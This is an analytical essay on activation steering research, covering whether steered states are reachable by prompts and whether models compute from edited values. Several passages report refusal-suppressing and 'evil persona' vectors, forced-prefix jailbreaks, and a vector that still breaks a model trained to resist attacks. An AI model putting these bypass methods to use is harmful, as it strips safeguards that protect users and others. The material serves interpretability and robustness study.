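The researchers who first steered GPT-2-XL remarked in 2023 that probably no prompt would produce the activations their method induced, but they gave no argument for this. In April 2026, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* set out to prove it. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space, so the title means that some activations can't be reached from any prompt. If this is right, steering isn't "only prompting" in the sense of putting the model into an internal state that some text would also have produced.

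The proof that no prompt can exactly reproduce the steered state is convincing, with some reservations. But similar reasoning shows that two different prompts never produce the same state either, so the result settles less of the dispute than the paper's title suggests.

### Finitely many prompts in a continuous space

A model has a finite vocabulary and can read only a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. Activations can vary continuously, so the states that prompts produce at any layer are isolated points in the space of possible activations.

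Adding a vector v with coefficient c before layer l changes the activation at a position from its ordinary value h(s) to h(s) + c · v. Another prompt s′ produces the same activation only if

c · v = h(s′) − h(s)

Finitely many prompts give finitely many differences on the right-hand side, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling one of them. The paper's theorem for random vectors is essentially this argument, with the model's weights also drawn at random.

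Useful steering vectors, however, aren't random. They come from activations on real prompts, and at least one of them produces an activation that a prompt can also produce. Subtracting the activation for a space from the activation for "weddings", then adding the difference to the activation for a space, gave exactly the activation for the typed word. Anyone offering a general proof therefore has to explain why other vectors built from prompts don't do the same.

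### Why coincidences have probability zero

The method of proof comes from earlier work on whether models lose information about their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token. "Almost surely" means that if training starts from random weights, the probability that the two activations end up identical is zero.

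The argument relies on each step in a standard transformer being real-analytic, meaning that near any point the function equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − y is zero along a parabola, which has no area, so a random point in the plane will almost surely miss it.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight θ, and prompt A gives the activation θ while prompt B gives θ². The difference between the activations, θ − θ², is zero only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a random θ is almost surely neither. Nobody can solve the corresponding equation for a real transformer, but one setting of the weights at which the two prompts give different activations is enough to show that the difference isn't zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by hand, for instance by making an attention head copy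 the first token at which the prompts differ.

The proof shows that training has probability zero of moving the weights into the exceptional set, because each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map. A step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region that has volume into one that has none, except at points that have probability zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts drawn from web text, Wikipedia and code, and found none. They then took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared another 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none.

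For a steering vector that is a difference of means, the quantity that must not be zero is

h(s′) − h(s) − c · v

The vector now depends on the weights too, but in a real-analytic way, so the same reasoning applies. In the toy model, suppose a third prompt gives the activation θ³, and the vector is θ³ − θ. Steering prompt A then gives θ³, which equals prompt B's θ² only when θ is 0 or 1. But if the vector is prompt B's activation minus prompt A's, steering A gives θ² whatever the weight is, so it always matches prompt B. The wedding vector is an example of this.

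To exclude such cases, the steering paper assumes that each side of the contrast contains at least two prompts, that the prompts aren't all the same length, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side. The last assumption, taken literally, fails for chat models because their prompts all start with the same formatting tokens. The failure is probably harmless, since whatever the two sides share cancels in the subtraction.

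The remaining theorem covers the case where someone chooses a vector to force a match at one position and then adds it at every position. The next position would match only if the two prompts' activations differed by exactly the same vector there, which again has probability zero.

The original activation addition method, with its single padded pair and few altered positions, satisfies none of these conditions. But the result of Nikolaou's group is enough to cover it. Suppose the vector alters the first position of a text and leaves the fifth unchanged. Just before layer l, the fifth position still has its ordinary activation, which only the original five tokens can produce. A matching prompt would have to begin with those five tokens, so its first position would have the unaltered activation. In the wedding experiment, the altered position matched a text starting with "weddings", while the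 later positions matched only a text starting with a space. So no single prompt reproduces all the activations, even though one prompt reproduces the altered activation exactly.

### Recovering a prompt from its activations

If every prompt has its own activations, it should be possible to recover a prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SipIt tries tokens in the first position until one produces the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with 50,257 to the power of 20 possible prompts. SipIt recovered 100 such prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. It tolerates noise in the activations smaller than half the distance between the two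 closest candidates.

The non-surjectivity paper reports a test of SipIt on steered activations from three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. One steering vector suppressed refusals and was tested on ten harmful requests. The other was for an "evil" persona and was tested on ten questions, such as how to get ahead in a career. The algorithm recovered every prompt from ordinary activations, with a distance of about zero between the observed activation and the best candidate. With steered activations, it found no match for even the first token of any prompt in any model.

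The failed search is enough, without any theorem, to rule out every prompt that lines up with the original position by position. It covered the whole vocabulary without finding a match at the first position, and a prompt that doesn't match there can't match everywhere. But the search didn't cover prompts with extra words in front, and the token-level reading is about those prompts.

To find the prompt closest to the steered activations, the researchers also picked the nearest token at each position. The result was usually the original prompt, which the model answered normally. For example, the steered Llama told a career-minded user not to hesitate to sabotage others, but the reconstructed prompt led to advice about setting clear goals.

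The researchers found this surprising, but the geometry largely explains it. At the layer where the vector enters, the steered activation lies exactly c · |v| from the original one, where |v| is the vector's length, so the distance to the original prompt measures only how large the addition was. If another token's activation differs from the original token's by u, it is closer to the steered state only if

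2c · (v · u) > u · u

Recovering the original prompt therefore means that the vector didn't move the activation far enough towards any other token's activation. The same thing happened at the higher coefficients the researchers tried. This is evidence against steering making a position look as if it held a different word. The evidence would be stronger if the vector were for something like "wedding", since nobody would expect an evil persona to work by swapping single words.

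### Up to 64 examples in front of the request

In a further experiment, the researchers placed between 1 and 64 examples before a new request, each pairing a harmful request with the steered model's answer. They ran the unsteered model on this prompt and compared its activations, at the positions of the new request and its answer, with those of the steered model without the examples.

In Llama, the activations were closest to the steered state with no examples and moved further away as the researchers added more, even though 32 or 64 examples often stopped the model from refusing. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly, but no number of examples brought it close to zero. The researchers concluded that the examples and the vector have similar effects but work differently.

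They may be right, but this distance is a poor way to show it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector moves an activation 5 units in some direction. The examples move it 4 units in that direction and 6 units at right angles to it, because they also change the topic, length and format of the context:

distance without examples = 5

distance with examples = √(1² + 6²) ≈ 6.1

The examples supply 80% of the vector's change but still leave the model further from the steered state than it would be with no examples. Measuring how far the examples moved the activations along the vector would have been more informative. Looking at later layers would also have helped, because the sycophancy measurements in *Steer Like the LLM* had shown steered and prompted runs becoming more alike after the injection.

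The behaviour didn't match well either. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrases from a list of refusals. In one published sample with 64 examples, the model responded to a hacking request by offering a "social media program to promote a secure network". That answer counts as a success, but the model didn't do what the steered model did, so there is little reason to expect their activations to match.

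In smaller trials, the researchers also used an automatic prompt optimiser, which produced an instruction that spelled out the opening of the steered answer and forbade refusals. The model refused anyway. They also showed Llama the steered answer and told it to copy the text. Llama copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match those of the steered state.

Finally, they trained up to 15 artificial tokens to place before a request. These are vectors that needn't correspond to any words, so they can do everything the same number of real tokens can, and more. They didn't reproduce the steered answers either. The theorems apply only to real tokens, so they don't predict this failure. Text in front of a request may be unable to have this vector's effect, or the training may not have found the right values. Until we know which, the failed searches for real words are also weak evidence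 that no such text exists.

### Two paraphrases never share a state

The result from Nikolaou's group implies that "Keep it short" and "Please be brief" put the model into different states, and that adding a space to either instruction would also change the state. If an exact mismatch proved that steering isn't prompting, it would also prove that the two instructions aren't equivalent in any sense that matters. People who say that a vector works like a prompt presumably mean that it resembles some prompt about as closely as prompts with the same meaning resemble one another.

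This also weakens the non-surjectivity paper's criticism of the Bayesian account, in which examples supply evidence and a vector changes the starting belief. The paper calls that account a useful abstraction but argues that the two methods aren't mechanistically equivalent, because there may be no series of examples that reproduces the steered activations. However, the account's formula equates vectors and examples only in their effect on the log-odds of an answer. Two different series of examples can also have the same effect on those odds without producing the same activations.

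The theorems also assume exact real numbers, while computers round. If each of the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3.1-8B activation takes up 16 bits, there are at most 2 to the power of 65,536 possible activations. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must end in the same state. The researchers acknowledge that their theorems don't cover rounding. In practice it seems to matter little. Their results were similar in a Llama model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in rounded models. But for a real model, the conclusion should be that nobody is likely to find a matching prompt, rather than that none exists.

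### How close is close enough?

A useful measurement would compare the distance from the steered state to the nearest prompted state with the distance between the states produced by two prompts that have the same effect. Nikolaou and colleagues compared unrelated prompts and found that the closest pair among 100,000 in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. Distances from different layers therefore aren't comparable, and these figures don't show how far apart paraphrases are. The paper that proves the non-surjectivity theorems leaves approximate matches to future work.

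*Steer Like the LLM* comes closest to the needed comparison. From layer 10 onwards, its all-layer method produced activations closer to the prompted ones than a reworded instruction did. By this standard, the steered states were well within the range that prompts produce, although an exact match is no more likely than with any other added vectors. Ordinary vectors aren't trained to imitate a prompt, so they may end up much further away.

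Distance alone is an unreliable guide to behaviour, because large differences in some directions may not affect it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different vectors added at one layer can have indistinguishable effects on the model's behaviour. If so, a vector that leads to an unreachable state could have the same effect as one that leads very near a reachable state. Exact agreement is even possible later in the computation, because Zhu and Zhu's condition requires only that the attention heads' combined output match, whatever the state of the altered token.

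Other evidence suggests that closeness to ordinary activations does matter. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses simple questions about ordered concepts, such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers moved the activations from one concept to another either in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, or along a curved surface fitted to the activations the model normally produces. If the days of the week lay around a circle, for example, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut across the middle, where no day lies.

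Moving along the fitted surface gave outputs that resembled the model's natural ones, while moving along the straight line gave outputs far from them. The researchers also worked backwards, starting with a natural-looking sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed nearly the same path as the fitted surface. The two methods differ in how near their points are to states that prompts do produce. Whether a prompt could produce those points exactly can't explain the contrast, because an arbitrary point on the surface is no more likely to be the exact state of some prompt than a point on the line.

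Researchers can also search directly for text that brings a model close to a steered state. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) does this by adapting GCG, a search method that improves a string of tokens by swapping them one at a time. The paper first adds a vector at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, and records the resulting activations there. It then searches for a suffix to the user's message that produces nearly the same activations at those tokens without steering. It uses the formatting tokens because they are the same for every prompt, whereas the words of a reply vary from run to run.

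This method addresses the question the theorems leave open and, unlike the SipIt test, allows for extra words. The paper describes it as a way to reproduce a vector's effect with text alone. To judge how prompt-like a vector is, we would want to know how much more of the gap the best suffix closes than an unrelated suffix of the same length, and whether it changes the replies in the same way the vector does. The best suffix may also be gibberish. That would still show that the state is approximately reachable, but not that the vector acts like any instruction a person would write.

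### A model that resists the text but not the vector

Comparing behaviour doesn't depend on distances. In the non-surjectivity paper, researchers forced chat models to begin their answers to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here", and compared this with steering against refusal. The figures are the share of answers without a refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | Starts with "Here" | Steering |
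|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained to resist attacks | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

The measure is loose, since Gemma "complied" with almost half of the requests without any attack. In the two ordinary Llama models, forcing one word worked nearly as well as adding the vector, much as forcing "To" did in the mathematics experiments. The version of Llama-3-8B in the last row had been through latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's activations while training it to keep refusing. The forced word had no effect on that model, but the vector still made it comply in 91% of cases.

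This is better evidence of a practical difference than the exact mismatch, because here steering makes the model do something that the text doesn't. But it rests on a single, very simple textual attack. To show that only steering can overcome the model's resistance, the researchers would have had to try a wide range of prompts, including long series of examples and suffixes optimised to match the steered activations.

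## Whether the model computes from the edited state

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) directly tests what a model's later layers do with a steered state. The distance between steered and prompted states doesn't show this. The paper distinguishes an edit that changes a value the model goes on to use from one that only pushes the output towards an answer. Both can produce the same answer, so the test is to change the next step of the task. If the model is using the edited value, the result should change with the step.

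### A puzzle in which order matters

For this the researchers needed a task where the correct consequence of every edit is known in advance. In their puzzle, the model reads a series of moves and keeps track of a state with eight possible values. One version follows the rules for multiplying quaternions, a kind of number for which order matters:

i · i = j · j = −1, i · j = k, j · i = −k

The state is 1, i, j or k, with a plus or minus sign, and each move multiplies it from the left by i, j or one of their inverses. Starting from 1, the move i followed by j gives j · i = −k, while the opposite order gives k. Counting the moves is enough to work out whether the state is 1, i, j or k, but the sign depends on the order of the moves. A second version of the puzzle uses the symmetries of a square. In the prompts, arbitrary letters stand for the states and moves.

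Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move before giving the final state. The sign has its own token in this trace. They left the text unchanged and, at that token just before layer 12, added the difference between the average activations for the two signs, restricted to 16 of the 3,584 possible directions.

Suppose the trace has reached −k and the edit changes the internal value to k. The possible explanations predict these signs for the next state:

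| | Next move is i | Next move is j |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, model computes from −k | plus (j) | minus (−i) |
| Model computes from the edited value, k | minus (−j) | plus (i) |
| Edit pushes the output towards "plus" | plus | plus |
| Edit pushes the output towards "minus" | minus | minus |

The next sign matched the edited value in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. The researchers then kept the edited state and swapped the next move, using cases where the two moves call for different signs. The model gave the sign that fitted the actual move more often than the other sign, by 57 and 68 percentage points respectively.

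The edit might still have carried over an answer the model had already worked out elsewhere. To check, the researchers copied the activation from another trace in which the same state had led to the opposite next sign. The model followed the move in its own text in 80% and 90% of cases. The main results also held in Mistral-7B. Models trained on the same problems without the written states performed at chance on the editing test, so training on traces made the value editable. The researchers call such a value a register.

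When the model wrote its own trace, the final answer followed the edit in 72% and 85% of cases. These results add less evidence than they seem to, because the model writes the altered next state into the trace and can continue from that text.

The experiment clearly shows a model computing from an edited value, but it also fits the token-level reading, because the sign is a token in the trace and the edit makes later layers behave much as if the opposite token were there. However, the edit doesn't affect the model by quite the same route as a typed sign. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect, yet with that connection blocked, the unedited model still predicted the next sign correctly about 80% of the time. A typed sign evidently influences the prediction by other routes too, perhaps through the layers below the edit.

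Shih and colleagues then steered the same model with a function vector, a steering vector built from the average outputs of a few influential attention heads. It produced the intended next sign in 64% of new cases. It was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and its cosine similarity to that edit was only 0.254, so the researchers conclude that it doesn't write directly into the register. But a long vector can contain a good deal of a shorter one even if the two point in rather different directions. The amount is the length multiplied by the cosine:

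2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56

By this rough calculation from median values, the function vector contains just over half of the register edit, along with much else. That might be enough to change the sign in many cases. Adding only this part of the vector would test this.

### Copying the state of a working prompt

Ordinary language tasks have no known rule for updating a state, so for these Shih and colleagues asked a weaker question: does a function vector recreate the activation that a working prompt produces? They had Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new word. In the correct prompts, the examples were properly matched, as in "dog" with "perro". In the shuffled prompts, the same answers were assigned to the wrong words. Every test started from a shuffled prompt and tried to recover the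 right answer, as measured by

margin = log p(right answer) − log p(alternative answer)

As a reference, the researchers replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and at every layer after it. The last of these replacements directly determines the next token, so the reference amounts to the correct prompt's own effect, at least on the first token of the answer. It raised the margin by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the alternative by about 82 and 14. The other results are fractions of this gain:

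| Change to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector, same length as the full-strength one | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length as the full-strength one | 0.175 | −0.316 |

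"Natural size" means the distance between the activations that the correct and shuffled prompts produce at that layer. The median distance was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The full-strength vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, or 77 and 26 times as much. (This is a stricter yardstick than the length of the activation itself, which the "Anger" vector had exceeded nearly tenfold.)

If steering worked by recreating the correct prompt's state at that layer, copying that state should have worked at least as well as adding the vector. Copying it did almost nothing, so these vectors are not hidden prompts in the sense of producing the same internal state. Unlike the mismatch in the proof that steered states are unreachable, this difference between steered and prompted states is large and affects the outcome.

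The choice of layers probably explains much of it, however. The researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but the heads whose outputs they averaged are all at layer 13 or higher, so in a normal run those heads haven't yet written anything to the last position. There may be little about the task to copy at layers 7 and 8, which would also explain why the natural distance is so small. The shuffled examples also remained in place for later heads to read. The vector may supply early and strongly what the correct prompt supplies later. Copying the activation from just above those heads would be a fairer test, and the researchers acknowledge that the task state may form at a later layer or in other positions.

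The vectors also haven't been shown to set the model's own variable for "past tense" or "Spanish". In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the right one. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it measured the margin between the correct answer and an alternative from the same set of outputs. For the Qwen task, the alternative would be the past tense of another verb. The margin therefore measures whether the model picks the right verb, and a vector could raise it without strengthening the past tense. In Llama, only the right vector worked, but this shows only that the vector's direction matters.

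*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a way to control a concept, but not necessarily an internal variable for it. To claim that the model has such a variable, one would also want evidence that the direction works in new settings, affects little else, and combines properly with the model's other computations. The register edit did combine properly with other computations, in a narrow setting, but the function vectors in the language tasks have not been tested for this.

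Very long vectors may also work through "hidden pathways", which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as parts of a network that are inactive on ordinary inputs but affect behaviour during an intervention. If a vector 77 times the natural size works this way, its success is weak evidence of how the model normally forms the past tense or how it would respond to extra words. Unusual activations can also be harmless, and Shih and colleagues didn't test whether theirs were.

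They tested whether the model quickly turns the vector into a lasting representation of the task by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it again at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect survived only if they left the vector in until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The later layers evidently still depended on the vector. This counts against a concept variable that forms early and then persists without the vector. It is weaker evidence about whether the vector acts like a prompt, because a typed word also stays available to attention heads in many layers, and removing it halfway through the model might also eliminate its effect.

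### Following the letter or the meaning

Vectors built from answer letters allow a simpler test for output bias, because researchers can change what the letters mean. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used contrastive activation addition to build vectors from questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If A now means "expected", a vector that encodes that judgement should favour A, while a vector that encodes only the letter should still favour C.

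The vectors mostly shifted the models toward a particular letter, not toward the meaning assigned to it. Under the original assignment, they shifted the log-odds between the two relevant letters by 4.63, averaged over four models. Under the five other assignments, the shift between those same letters was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift between the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Similarly, when Shih and colleagues reassigned two arbitrary answer labels, the unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the function vector's effect did not reverse.

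On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, Gao's vectors followed the meaning under all five reassignments. This difference may be due to steering depth rather than the dataset, since Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers for those judgements but about three-quarters of the way up for the social norms. When they tried several depths on the norms, vectors added halfway up followed the meaning slightly more than the letter, while those added higher up followed the letter more. The position of the source activation mattered even more. Taking the activation from the end of the scenario, before the answer options, removed 98% of the letter effect.

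A vector with letter bias can still have a real effect on free text. Gao and colleagues retested the published Llama 2 vectors and found that the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made open-ended answers more sycophantic.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) gives the clearest case of a pure output bias. It studied a small Llama model that labelled nearly every statement as following from the one before, accepting, for example, that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. A vector added at layer 13 of 16 corrected all of these errors. But on rules the model already handled, the vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now labelled valid inferences as contradictions. Adding a constant to the label's score matched the vector's accuracy on three other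 reasoning tests. The vector had its full effect when added only at the label's own token and no effect when added only to the written reasoning before it.

That vector did not repair the model's reasoning, at least at the strength chosen. According to the paper's text, no strength would have done so, but its figures list perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at three weaker settings. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The vector was also likely to capture the label from the start, since the model's successes were almost all on one label and its failures on the other.

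An output bias is evidence against the concept-level reading, but it doesn't distinguish steering from prompting, because telling the model to answer "contradiction" would presumably cause the same errors.

### From signs to sentiment

The register experiment is hard to transfer to sentiment or topic. Shih and colleagues trained their model to write the relevant value as a single token, and they knew exactly how each move should change it. But a review's sentiment isn't held in a single token, and no rule determines what the next sentence must be. The figures of 77 and 26 don't transfer either, because they come from one task and one layer per model, which the researchers had selected because steering worked well there, and from a method that builds its vectors differently from activation addition.

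Natural-sized vectors can work in ordinary language when they are added where the model would normally hold the information. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined models that had to learn that a codename such as "City 12345" stood for London. The paper subtracted the codename's activation from the average activation for "London" and added the difference at the codename's last token. This worked well on test questions when done in early layers. The method resembles the register edit, and it is also close to replacing one word with another. But vectors trained for the same purpose pointed in quite different directions, so imitating a word replacement may be only one way to get this result.

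*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports edits to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Swapping the strengths of the internal directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" changed the answer from one sport to the other. In another test, they added a direction for "lightning" while the model read a user message saying that a thought might have been implanted. The model didn't mention lightning until it reported the thought. A constant push towards saying "lightning" would have affected the earlier part of the reply too, but reading the word in the message might well have had the same effect as the edit.

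The same researchers also built ordinary concept vectors by subtracting average activations for other concepts. They split each vector into a part made from a few of these word-linked directions and a remainder. The word-linked part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They then rescaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swapping test. Swapping the word-linked part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Most of an ordinary concept vector may therefore contribute little to what the model can report, though it could still affect tone or style.

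Keeping the concept and changing the question is a closer parallel to changing the next move. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, notes that once "France" is active in this part of the model, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general method in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They choose the later operations only after an internal state has formed, and compare states by the range of responses that follow. In a blind test, the method identified the correct kind of internal organisation in 14 of 16 artificial systems.

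Ordinary steering vectors have already passed a modest version of this test. In the persona experiments, adding the same vector made the model favour "Yes" or "No" depending on the statement, as a written description of the persona presumably would.

Most of the evidence on sentiment and topic concerns the model's output. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found that vectors could control both in summaries, but high strengths caused repetition and factual errors. Prompting preserved quality but gave weaker control, and combining the two methods gave the strongest control. These results don't show whether the model was computing from a changed opinion or just choosing more negative words.

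Questions with opposite answers could help show whether a model computes from the edited state. Researchers could add a vector for negative sentiment while a model reads a neutral restaurant review, remove the vector, and then ask whether the writer would go back and whether the writer would complain to the manager. A model that computes from a negative opinion should lean towards "no" on the first question and "yes" on the second, whereas a push towards negative words should favour "no" on both. Asking the same questions after adding a typed complaint to the review would show whether the vector's effect carries over to new questions as the effect of text does.
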